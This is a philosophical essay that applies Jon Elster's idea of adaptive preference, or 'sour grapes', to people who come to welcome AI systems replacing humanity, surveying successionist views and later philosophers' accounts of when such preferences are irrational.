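# Sour grapes and adaptive preference in attitudes to AI replacing humanity

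## The fable, the successionists and the question

"Sour grapes" means thinking less of a thing because one cannot have it. The phrase comes from Aesop's fable of a hungry fox who jumps for grapes on a high vine, misses, and walks away saying they were sour. His opinion of their taste has changed, though he has learned only that they are out of reach. The philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls the result an adaptive preference, one that shifts because a person believes an option is out of reach, through a process the person does not control or notice. The opposite, thinking better of an unwanted thing because it seems likely or certain to arrive, is called a "sweet lemon".

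Someone who follows artificial intelligence (AI) closely might come to believe that AI will one day replace humanity and that this will be terrible. Some years later she still believes it will happen, perhaps more firmly than before, but she now thinks it will be good. An argument about which beings matter morally may have convinced her. Or she may have lived with the forecast for so long that she stopped wanting what it ruled out. These two histories look much alike from the outside, and they may look alike to her as well.

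Elon Musk's public remarks roughly follow this pattern. In 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the boot loader for a digital superintelligence (the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do), but that this was unfortunately increasingly probable. A year later, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace our species. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Musk has accepted the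 possibility. His one-line post is too short to show whether he now wants it, let alone what changed his mind.

### What successionists believe

AI succession means AI systems taking humanity's place, either in steering the future or as the beings whose lives give it value. Successionism is the view that this would be good, or at least no loss.

The idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected intelligent machines to displace the human race and described them as its offspring. He wrote about the prospect with much more excitement than grief.

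The most eminent successionist today is probably Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton writes that one can view AI as "the inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". The phrase "in which case" is ambiguous. If it refers to "inevitable", Sutton is moving straight from what will happen to how people should feel about it. If it refers to "next big step", he is relying on a judgement that the step is a good one, and its inevitability adds nothing to the argument.

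His other remarks favour the second reading. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from David A. Price's 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on people of this outlook. Sutton told Price that he sees nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thinks their end would be OK. This is a conditional claim about value, and it would apply just as well if people could easily prevent AI succession. He also makes a moral argument about the AI systems themselves. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports him arguing that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and that humans should not resist their rise.

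Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, coined the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI with so much power and wisdom that people would "gladly prefer" to leave life's future in its hands and not in their own. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces the definition in an extract from a magazine report on a symposium he held. Because the definition includes "gladly", an AI would not count as worthy merely by winning a struggle with humanity, so Faggella is not committed to welcoming whatever successor comes.

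These people have different events in mind. In control succession, AI systems make the decisions that set the direction of the world, though humans may still be alive and even comfortable. In experiential succession, AI systems have replaced humans as the beings whose lives matter, and whatever is good or bad in the universe happens to those systems.

Some supporters of control succession would be horrified by the experiential kind. Teslo describes a vision called "handover", in which humanity survives and entrusts its future to an AI. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and for humanity, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it had the goals they wanted it to have. In his version, humans benefit. Experiential succession can also happen without control succession,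 for example if a population freely decided, over several generations, to have digital heirs instead of children. It therefore matters which loss a successionist has in mind, because a person might have talked himself out of wanting self-government while caring as much as ever that humans survive.

Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term hides a larger group, people who reject replacement by AI systems but still want biological humanity to give way to "posthumans", such as human minds uploaded to computers. This may well be right about what people in Silicon Valley want. But someone who hopes to live on as an uploaded mind still expects to get the grapes in another form, so there is much less reason to suspect him of sour grapes.

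### How common the view is

Nobody seems to have counted the successionists, so the only evidence of their number is the impressions of reporters and insiders, which conflict less than they first appear to. Price called successionism a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told him that such sentiments came up regularly when AI researchers talked at dinners and parties. Lanier also said that few people hold the belief, but that those who do are in positions of great influence.

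Sigal Samuel, however, writes in Vox that this is "not a fringe view". Her evidence is the guest list of a second Faggella symposium, in New York in September 2025, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. The list is good evidence of the view's reach but little evidence of how many people hold it, since people attend events for many reasons. The best evidence of numbers in her report is Faggella's welcome to a dissenting former congressman, whom he told that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, had overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, but she did not think the position common. The writer David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*,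 calls the view's adherents a growing but still small chorus.

There are survey figures on neighbouring questions, and it is easy to mistake them for figures on this one. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports polling of the American public, 47.9% of participants in 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. This is a forecast. In the same survey 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world, which is not what one would expect from people looking forward to the event. (The forecast itself may be a loose one: 57.2% also agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least one participant in twenty must have agreed with both statements.)

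The best-known survey of specialists has a similar limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI researchers' estimates of the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate question covered how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad result. Respondents could not record the view that extinction would be bad for humans but good on the whole.

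More recent polling shows no sign that the public is warming to the idea. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans say they are worried about AI, and that the share who say they are angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People may be worried or angry about AI for reasons unrelated to succession. The share of AI researchers who are successionists is still unknown.

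### Grapes and lemons

Aesop's fox has only the grapes to revalue, because he gets nothing in their place. A person who comes round to AI succession has two things to revalue. A human-led future corresponds to the grapes, because she wanted it and now thinks it is out of reach. AI succession corresponds to the lemon, because she did not want it and now thinks it is coming.

Successionists and their acquaintances make remarks about both the grapes and the lemon. Three examples concern the grapes. Price noticed in the people he wrote about a distaste, at least in the abstract, for the human body, which they see as slow, fragile and ripe for obsolescence. Lanier had heard people at AI conferences say that people with children become excessively committed to the human species. Faggella told his New York audience that trying to preserve the species as it is would be silly. In the same talk he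 made a remark about the lemon, comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and suggesting that AI might carry the flame much further and have experiences of bliss that humans could never dream of. None of this shows that anybody's preferences have adapted, because a person who had reached successionism by careful argument, with no thought of what was likely, could say all of these things.

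It helps to separate the two halves because either can reverse a preference on its own. Suppose someone rates a human-led future at 10 and AI succession at 2. She could come to prefer succession by lowering the first rating to 1, raising the second to 11, or moving both part of the way. An interviewer who asks only which future she prefers can't tell which of these happened. But a reason to lower the first rating would have to be something discouraging she had learned about human life, while a reason to raise the second would have to be something encouraging about the lives or choices of AI systems. If both ratings have moved and she has reasons for only one change, something other than those reasons caused the other change.

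The fable fits the case imperfectly in two important ways. First, the fox has direct evidence that he cannot reach the grapes, because he jumped and missed, whereas the belief that AI succession is unavoidable is a forecast about what companies, governments and machines will do. Second, the fox's opinion of the grapes does not affect whether he can reach them, but if enough people who build or regulate AI decide that a human-led future was never worth much, they may stop trying for it, which would help put it out of reach.

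People tend to forget that the grapes in the fable may really have been sour. Even if they were, the fox's remark is flawed, because he would have said the same whatever they tasted like.

### Predicting, accepting, endorsing and promoting

A good deal of confusion about successionism comes from running together four attitudes that a person can take to an outcome.

Predicting that AI will replace humanity is the weakest of the attitudes toward it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, guessed in a 2017 blog post, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, that humans would either be the boot loader for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with it. He made plain that he preferred the merger. Altman was describing fading away as something that might happen, while Musk, nine years later, was judging much the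 same event when he used the phrase "a great success condition".

Accepting an outcome means ceasing to fight it, or to be tormented by it, without judging it good. Teslo opens her essay with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He tells her that this is not his preferred outcome, but he believes that nobody can now stop superintelligence and he sees no other option. He adds that it is still much better than what he fears most, which is that everyone might die. He ranks a human-led future first, rule by AI second and everyone's death last. He settles for the second because he thinks the first is no longer possible. He may be wrong about that, but his ranking has not changed, so this is not a case of sour grapes.

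Endorsing an outcome means judging it good, or preferable to the alternatives. Sutton does this when he says that AI should be embraced. Endorsement is not always easy to distinguish from acceptance. One of Samuel's companions after the New York symposium, a researcher at a major AI company, said that it would be okay if humans did not survive, because AI systems learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Although "okay" suggests acceptance, he belongs among the successionists because he gave a reason why nothing important would be lost, which is a value judgement.

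Promoting an outcome means working to bring it about because one wants it. Faggella organises symposia and runs a podcast. One of the podcast's aims, according to the page for its episode with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is to work out how to "define and create a worthy successor". The employee in Teslo's essay probably does more than any podcast to bring AI rule closer, since he helps to build the systems, but he would rather have something else, so he does not promote it in this sense.

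Journalists switch between these attitudes without much warning. Price's essay was about people who are "untroubled" by the possibility that AI might push humanity aside, but Landymore's article about the essay for the website Futurism was headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

The suspicion of sour grapes applies to people who come to endorse AI succession only because they predict it. Some writers think successionism spreads this way, because endorsing succession relieves the discomfort of expecting something dreadful. Shapiro, by contrast, says he used to believe in human replacement and no longer does, though he still finds the arguments for it compelling. And some people who go from dread to approval will have had good reasons for changing their minds.

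When a person welcomes AI succession after once dreading it, we can ask whether her change of mind was a reasonable way of coming to terms with the future she expects, and whether others should count her approval as evidence that succession would be good. These questions can have different answers, because she might be wise to make her peace with what she cannot prevent, and we might still learn no more about AI succession from her approval than we learn about the grapes from the fox's remark.

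## How Elster explains adaptive preference

Elster took up the fox and the grapes to criticise utilitarianism in a paper for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a slightly different version of which became the third chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983). Utilitarianism is roughly the theory that a society should choose whatever gives its members the most welfare, and many utilitarians count people as better off the more they get of what they want. Elster asked why this should be the standard when what people can get may already have shaped what they want. By that standard, a fox who goes without grapes he thinks are sour has lost nothing. But he thinks they are sour only because he expected to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

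The same circular reasoning could arise about AI succession. Suppose the staff of an AI company had heard for years that nobody could stop AI from replacing humanity, and had come to welcome it for that reason. If surveyed, few of them would say they minded losing a human-led future. It would be odd to cite that survey as a reason not to try to give them that future.

### How the ranking changes

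Lena, an invented engineer, trains models at a large AI company. At first she wants humans to go on running the world. After a few years she decides that they won't, because too many companies and governments are racing to build systems that will outdo humans. She now wants something she believes she can't have, and Elster thinks that wanting a great many unattainable things is "very hard to live with". Then the strain eases, and she finds that a human-led future no longer appeals to her much and that she would rather have AI succession.

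Whether this counts as adaptation depends on how the last step happened. Lena came to care less through a causal process that operated, in Elster's phrase, "behind my back", and not by deciding to. He suggests that one such process may be the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs, wants or actions conflict, which the psychologist Leon Festinger described in the 1950s. Elster likens the process to a drive. It moves Lena towards relief without her having to want it or know that she is getting it.

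Let *x* be a human-led future and *y* AI succession, and let Lena's feasible set be the options she believes can still come about. At first both are in the set and she prefers *x* to *y*. Then she concludes that *x* is no longer possible, and her preference for *x* weakens or reverses. She has learned nothing new about what *x* or *y* would be like, and her preference would not have changed if she had still believed *x* was possible. This notation describes the change but does not explain it. Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, judged that the formal theories of preference change proposed up to then did not provide a firm understanding of the phenomenon.

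The phrase "nothing new about *x*" can be hard to apply. If Lena thinks humans will lose control because they can never agree on anything, her forecast also gives her information about how well humans would run the future. The part of her change of mind based on that information would be a response to evidence, even though she got it along with the news that the option had gone.

Elster offers, "quite tentatively", a formal condition that autonomous preferences should meet. (By autonomous he means, roughly, that the person is in charge of how she came to have them, though he admits that he can't define the term.) If a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* under one feasible set, she should not strictly prefer *y* to *x* under another, whatever the two options are. She may become indifferent between options she used to rank, or start to rank options she was indifferent between. For example, if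 the fox likes raspberries better than strawberries, walking away from the grapes gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries.

In the 1982 paper, Elster also describes a free civilian who prefers being free to being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner to being a guard. Inside the camp, where freedom is no longer possible, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had only become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have credited him with Stoic self-mastery.

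This condition separates successionists who think AI succession would be no loss from those who think it would be better than a human-led future. Lena passes if she comes to think it would be no loss, because she has only moved from preference to indifference. Coming to think it better would reverse a strict preference, so she would fail unless she had learned something that explained the reversal.

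### Other ways Lena could have got there

Much of Elster's analysis consists of telling sour grapes apart from things that resemble it.

Lena might have changed her mind because she learned something. Elster considers a farm labourer who would rather stay on the land than earn more in a city. The economist Amartya Sen had observed that such a man may lose his reluctance to move once he has moved. If the labourer changed his mind because he found out what city life was like, his new preference should survive a return to the farm. If he had only grown used to the city and resigned himself to it, going back would restore his old preference. Elster treats this reversibility as one marker of adaptation. For Lena, the equivalent of returning to the farm would be news that a human-led future was possible after all, perhaps because the major governments had signed a treaty they could enforce. If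 that news restored her old preference, resignation would explain her change of mind better than learning would.

Elster himself says the marker isn't decisive. An addict's tastes can be irreversible even though he has learned nothing, and a person who has learned one thing may change back after learning another. Lena also can't test her preference the way the labourer can, because nobody has lived under AI succession. She can study how current AI systems behave, but she can't try living under it for a year.

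Sour grapes also differs from precommitment in the order of events. In sour grapes, people's wants change after their options narrow, whereas in precommitment they deliberately shut off options to protect what they already prefer, as Ulysses did when he told his crew to tie him to the mast. Lena's case would be precommitment if she had favoured AI succession from the start and for that reason gone to work on systems that humans could not switch off. The two can occur together, though. Some couples marry so that they won't leave each other on a whim, and Elster notes that the barrier may later be what keeps them wanting to stay. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses a soldier who asks to go to the front, and who may also hope that the fighting will make him braver. As an engineer, Lena has helped to narrow the feasible set to which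 her wants then adapted, even if she took the job only for the salary.

Lena's employer may well want her to be content. Elster grants that rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but he denies that this benefit explains the wants. Following the historian Paul Veyne's work on authority in the ancient world, he argues that subjects adapt because they themselves find frustration intolerable. So even if the company gains from a calm workforce, that doesn't show that anyone manipulated Lena. It would be different if managers had arranged talks on the inevitability of superintelligence to change what their engineers wanted. Elster thinks rulers can instil convenient values only when they aren't trying to. That seems too strong as a general rule, since advertisers often do it on purpose. His contrast also doesn't settle the mixed case in which managers promote only the forecast and Lena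 adapts her own preferences to it.

Lena might instead have chosen character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires to fit what is possible. Elster associates it with Stoic and Buddhist philosophy. She would notice that she was miserable, work out why, and try to want less of a say over the distant future. She would then be acting on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster expects the results to differ too. He says adaptation tends to overshoot and leave people meeker than their circumstances require, while a planner can at least aim to stop at the right point. Adaptation also usually downgrades what is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to upgrade what is left. A man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can learn to appreciate his wife's good points. Either will make him less frustrated, but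 appreciating his wife also gives him more to enjoy.

By this marker, it would be a bad sign if Lena talked mostly about how stupid and fragile humans are, and a better sign if she had come to admire something in their successors. The marker is only a tendency, and people also come to think more highly of what they are stuck with without planning to. Mongin adds that ordinary utility theory has trouble expressing the difference, because it has no absolute zero from which to measure whether one option has fallen or the other has risen.

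In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster regretted having been too enthusiastic about character planning in earlier work, and saw "hubris in the view that one can be the master of one's soul". Some states are harder to reach when a person tries to reach them, as sleep is for an insomniac, and calm about the end of human rule may be one of them. Later philosophers have disputed where the line between planning and adaptation falls. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's own text, and Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, draws it by whether the person is left with a coherent set of preferences.

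Elster calls a preference counteradaptive when a person wants something because they can't have it. A counteradaptive Lena would have longed more for a human-led future as it became less likely, or would have been keen on AI succession while it was science fiction and lost interest when it became likely. Elster's example is someone who wants to live in London when he is in Paris and in Paris when he is in London. Mongin objects that this person can move whenever he likes, so his preference depends on his location rather than his options. Elster thinks counteradaptive preferences are less of a problem for ethics than adaptive ones, because losing them makes a person both freer and happier, while losing an adaptive preference may make a person freer but more miserable.

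Counteradaptive wants can still ruin someone. Elster uses an example from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a lover of novelty counts any change as an improvement if it gives him more of whichever good he is currently short of. If he starts with ½ a unit of one good and 1½ of another, he will happily exchange these for ¾ and ½, then for ¼ and ¾, then for ⅜ and ¼, reducing his total from 2 units to ⅝. A series of small transfers of control to AI systems could ruin people in the same way if they judged each transfer by the tastes that the previous one had left them with.

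Finally, Lena might have changed how much weight she gives to different features of the future. Perhaps she always cared about both the survival of the human species and the amount of happiness in the universe, and now cares more about the happiness. Elster's 1982 list of contrasts does not include this kind of change, but people shift their weights in this way even in ordinary choices. *The Elasticity of Preferences*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports experiments in which people choosing between options with several attributes came to favour the attributes that supported the option they were leaning towards. When they repeated the task six to eight weeks later, their preferences had almost returned to where they started, and then shifted again to support the new choice, whichever it was.

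In those experiments, the act of choosing changed the weights. Lena's case would be one of sour grapes if her weights changed because she believed that humans could not stay in charge. *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints* (Welsch, 2004) models sour grapes as this sort of change. When two goals are close enough substitutes, the person in the model stops placing any weight on the one that is harder to attain. So if Lena says that she has merely come to care more about happiness, she has described her new preference but not what produced it.

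### Freedom to do otherwise

We seldom have direct evidence of how a want arose, so Elster looks for circumstances in which it could not have arisen by adaptation. If someone wants to do a thing and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped her want, though other disreputable processes may have. Lena wants to stay in her job and knows she could leave for another one tomorrow, so her wish to stay isn't sour grapes. She has no such freedom over AI succession, which she expects whether she wants it or not, so this test can't rule out that her attitude to it is adaptive.

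Elster does offer weaker evidence in such cases. He reasons that the further a person's wants go beyond what she can get, the less likely it is that availability shaped them. If Lena still badly wants other things she thinks impossible, such as a cure for her father's dementia while he is alive, her wants do not seem to shrink generally to fit what is possible. A small feasible set also leads to adaptation more easily. Anyone convinced that AI succession is unavoidable has a feasible set with only one member on this question. If she also prefers that future to every other she can imagine, Elster would suspect adaptation, although he allows that a person can reach the same position by deliberately reshaping her wants.

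### Changing a desire and changing a belief

Up to now Lena has changed what she wants. Under the same strain she might have changed what she believes. Elster treats this as a separate process, which he calls wishful thinking or rationalisation. It alters how a person perceives her situation, while adaptation alters how she evaluates it. He imagines missing a promotion that he had coveted. He could tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about the world. Or he could decide that the top job isn't worth having anyway, which is a change in what he values. (A character planner would find good uses for the leisure that a less prestigious job allows.)

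Lena might say of AI succession "I no longer care whether humans continue", to report that she has lost a desire, or "The AIs will surely be conscious and kinder", which is a prediction. Either might comfort her, but they are open to different objections. The prediction may be false, and a critic can ask what grounds she has for thinking that AI systems will have experiences at all, and why she says "surely". If her grounds are poor, she should give up the belief and whatever part of her approval rested on it. She may then find that she still cares about what she always cared about, and that a universe of unconscious machines would appal her.

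The remark about not caring does not depend on any fact about AI systems, so no such fact would have the same effect on it. The critic has to argue that humans are worth caring about, or take Elster's approach and ask how Lena came to stop caring.

The fable blurs this distinction. Sourness is a property of grapes, so the fox has expressed a belief, and in La Fontaine's version he calls apparently ripe grapes too green. For this reason the philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, calls the title case a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox is mistaken if he declares good grapes sour, but he would not be if he had simply stopped wanting them. Elster opens his *Sour grapes* chapter with a similar remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who wrote that the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through his desire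 and not by deceiving himself about the grapes.

A belief that comes from wishful thinking can still be true. Elster says it can even be well founded, if the person has good reasons for it but doesn't hold it because of them. Suppose scientists had built a strong case that AI systems are conscious, and Lena knew about it. If she would have been just as sure without their work, her belief would be both well founded and wishful.

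Beliefs and desires also reinforce each other. Lena might decide that AI systems will be kind because she has stopped minding their arrival, or that belief might be why she stopped minding. Elster describes such a loop in people's hopes of getting ahead. People want advancement more when they think it is likely, and wishful thinking then makes it seem likelier still. Similarly, once Lena likes the idea of AI succession, she may grow more confident that it is coming. The forecast that first changed her mind would then depend partly on what she wants.

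In the longer run, wishful thinking and adaptation can have opposite effects. *The American Soldier*, a study of troops in the Second World War, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this by excessive hopes, which are a fault in people's beliefs. Elster suggests that, alternatively, soldiers may stop suppressing the wish for promotion when it is common and fair enough, and so start to mind not having it. Similarly, a credible announcement that humans could keep control might leave Lena less contented.

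### Contentment against autonomy

If only contentment mattered, it would be kinder not to tell her. Elster's case against utilitarianism relies on a similar historical example, the Industrial Revolution in Britain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with pre-industrial wants would get 10 units of satisfaction from their own society, 7 from an industrial one and 8 from an industrial one that shared its benefits more widely. After industrialisation their wants have grown, and the same three societies would give them 3, 6 and 12. They now live in the second society, so their satisfaction has fallen from 10 to 6. They are frustrated because they can now picture something much better, but they would hate to go back.

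A utilitarian who works only with rankings can't say whether industrialisation was good, since people ranked the old society higher before it and the new one higher after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to recommend the old society, because its total is 10 and the new society's is 6. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks much of the earlier contentment came from resignation, and that industrialisation released people from it. He does not believe that the smallest loss of welfare must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He says nobody wants to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers, and he does not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting either.

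The argument relies on an intuition about autonomy that a determined utilitarian can reject. Elster himself also points to a gap in it. If the frustration came from unrealistic expectations and not from larger wants, the utilitarian could discount it as the product of false beliefs, and might then be able to approve of industrialisation after all. Elster offers two replies, admits to "less than perfect confidence" in them, and leaves readers to judge how much the gap matters. Mongin finds it puzzling that pre-industrial people could rate a society they could not have foreseen. Anyone who tries to rate life under AI succession today faces a difficulty at least as serious.

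Still, the example gives a reason not to judge a society by satisfaction alone. A population that had fully adapted to rule by AI systems might be more satisfied than one that still wanted to govern itself and did so with mediocre results. Anyone who only added up satisfaction would have to prefer the adapted population, however its preferences had formed. Elster thinks we have to ask how they formed, because two people can have identical preferences though only one of them has adapted. He concludes from this that "ethics needs history".

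## Which adaptive preferences are irrational?

Elster tells us to look at how Lena came to welcome AI succession, but he is much less clear about what would make that history a bad one. In *Sour Grapes* he treats autonomy as whatever remains once we set aside desires shaped by irrational processes. Colburn points out that this is circular. Elster says adaptation is bad because it damages autonomy, but if autonomy is just what remains without adaptation and similar processes, this doesn't explain why adaptation is bad.

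Later philosophers have given several other answers, which lead to different conclusions about Lena. To compare them, suppose that two years passed between her giving up on a human-led future and her welcoming AI succession, and that she learned nothing in that time about what either future would be like. When friends ask why she changed her mind, she sincerely says that people are cruel and short-sighted, and that minds without those faults would make better use of the universe. But she doesn't know that she would still want humans to stay in charge if she had concluded that they could.

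### Causes that have to stay hidden

Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process. Colburn objects that character planning has causes too, since planners are subject to the laws of physics. The fault also can't simply be that adaptation is unconscious, because hunger and tiredness come over us without our deciding on them, and nobody thinks that people lack autonomy when they eat out of hunger.

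Colburn proposes a narrower fault, which he calls covert influence. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it explains the preference only as long as she doesn't know that it does. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience come out wanting some. They would say they want it because it is delicious, but the real explanation is the hidden frames. Nobody who sincerely wanted ice cream could give the frames as her only reason.

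Colburn contrasts this with a gifted pianist who becomes a geneticist and looks for a cure for cancer, without ever comparing the two careers. She hasn't reflected on her choice any more than the cinema audience have on theirs. But she could explain it if someone asked, and an outsider would explain it in much the same way. Colburn thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. The geneticist has done this, but the people queuing for ice cream haven't, because the reasons they would give for wanting it have nothing to do with why they want it.

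By this standard, something is wrong with Lena's preference. She explains it by human cruelty, but a friend who knew the whole story would explain it by her forecast. Colburn says the fox could not keep citing the sourness of the grapes if he realised he believed they were sour only because he couldn't reach them. Likewise, Lena could not keep citing human cruelty if she realised it had come to seem decisive only because she had given up on a human-led future.

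"Could not" is a strong claim, though. Many people say they love their home town because they never had the chance to leave it, and knowing this doesn't seem to damage their affection. Colburn answers that the explanation changes once a person learns about it. Either she finds independent reasons for her preference, which then explain it, or she disowns it and it lingers as an unwanted craving. People who love their home towns don't obviously do either. Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, makes a weaker claim that seems closer to the truth. He says that coping strategies tend to work best when we are unaware of them and become less effective when we think too hard about them, which allows that some will still work after we notice them.

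Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, has a more basic objection. He suspects that Colburn has confused the reasons that caused a preference with the reasons that justify it. Suppose a colleague of Lena's became a vegetarian because she fell in love with one, and now defends her diet by talking about the suffering of farm animals. Her boyfriend caused the preference, but her justification for it is the animals' suffering, and that argument would be just as good or bad if she had never met him. Bruckner also distinguishes what first produced a preference from what sustains it, since she might leave her boyfriend and still not eat meat. He concludes that Colburn has not shown that there is anything wrong with covertly influenced preferences as such.

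This helps Lena a little, because human cruelty could still justify her change of mind even though the forecast may have caused it. But the vegetarian's arguments keep her off meat now, whatever started her, whereas Lena would drop her view tomorrow if the forecast changed. Although she cites human cruelty as her justification, it plays no part in sustaining her view. Bruckner mentions that Colburn's account could be repaired by counting a covertly influenced preference as defective only if its holder would repudiate it on learning where it came from. He thinks Colburn would be sympathetic to this. But then the repudiation is mostly what matters, and the hiddenness matters only because it delays the repudiation.

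Colburn's account may also accept too many adaptive preferences. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about what he calls self-abnegation, in which a person whose options have shrunk drastically sets out to get rid of the desires that now make her unhappy. A man serving a life sentence, for example, might train himself to stop wanting to be free. He knows what he is doing and why, so there is no covert influence. Colburn also requires that the man would, on reflection, approve of the kind of person he is trying to become, but a man in that position might well approve. If Lena had worked on herself in the same way, with a meditation timetable and a list of her remaining attachments to humanity, Colburn's account would not fault her either.

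### What Lena would say on reflection

Bruckner thinks that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers call irrational are rational. People often adapt their preferences to what is available, and we usually think well of them for it. A boy who isn't good enough to play football professionally may come to love coaching children, and it would be odd to call that irrational. For Bruckner, an adaptive preference is rational if its holder would endorse it on reflection, even if she has never reflected on it. In his reply to Colburn, he adds that the reflection must cover how the preference was formed as well as its content.

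For Bruckner, whether Lena's preference is rational depends on whether she would still endorse it after learning how she came to have it. Suppose her old diary shows that her opinion of humanity fell in the months after she gave up hope, and for no other reason. She might be appalled and feel that she had talked herself out of something she loved. If so, the preference was irrational all along, even during the years when it never troubled her. Or she might say that despair had only made her notice faults that were already there, and that she stands by her opinion of them. Then, on Bruckner's view, the preference is rational despite its origin.

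The standards a person uses to reflect on her preferences may have adapted too. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If she reflects, she will side with obedience, but most of us would say that her dislike of the dishes is more autonomous than her wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that the wife may have come to value obedience only because her society offered so little to independent-minded women, which would make her higher-order preference adaptive.

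The same thing could easily happen to Lena. While she was losing interest in a human-led future, she may also have come to believe that loyalty to one's species is a prejudice and that mature people accept change. If so, she will judge the diary by these beliefs when she reads it, see a younger woman who outgrew a prejudice, and endorse what happened. Asking her to reflect on the process as well as the result doesn't help if her view of what counts as a good process has changed too.

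Bruckner could require better reflection. Some reflection is too poor to count, since a person can think hard about contradictory preferences and approve of them all. But if we require her to know everything relevant about both futures, nobody will pass, and certainly nobody thinking about AI succession. We want a standard in between, a way to check Lena's new preference against attitudes that her forecast is unlikely to have affected.

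### One bunch of grapes

Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that sour grapes leaves a person without a coherent preference structure. If the fox finds grapes of the same colour and ripeness on a lower vine in another vineyard and eats them happily, his low opinion of the first bunch doesn't fit his opinion of grapes in general. He has changed his ranking of one particular thing but not his reasons for ranking things of that type. A character planner typically revises those reasons too, so that the new ranking follows from them. For example, a fox who had trained himself to prefer savoury food would also pass up the grapes in the second vineyard.

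We can do something similar with Lena. Suppose astronomers discovered a distant civilisation, exactly as cruel and short-sighted as ours, that was deciding whether to hand its world over to machines and could easily decline. If Lena hopes its members will keep control and learn to behave better, then human cruelty isn't really her reason for welcoming AI succession here. She has devalued continued control only in the case where she thinks it is out of reach. We would probably find this, because, as we have described her, she would still want humans to stay in charge if she thought they could.

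But she might give the other answer and be no better off. Zimmerman (2003), *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, describes a fox who persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. His preferences are coherent again, since he will refuse vermilion grapes wherever he finds them, but only because he has added a false general belief to his original mistake. Zimmerman objects that Bovens focuses too much on the content of the preferences people end up with and so overlooks important kinds of adaptation, and Colburn agrees. If Lena has gone from despairing of humanity to despising every creature that evolved, she will tell the astronomers that the aliens should hand over at once. Her view of humanity would then fit her view of other evolved creatures, but only because the adaptation has spread to them.

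Seena Eftekhari argues in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) that some adaptive preferences are irrational, at least on the face of it, because the person has changed what the reasons supporting them mean. For example, suppose the fox has always called a grape sour when it made his mouth pucker. After he fails to reach these grapes, he calls them sour too, though he can now mean only something like "not worth the trouble". He still says that he doesn't eat sour grapes, which sounds like the same principle as before.

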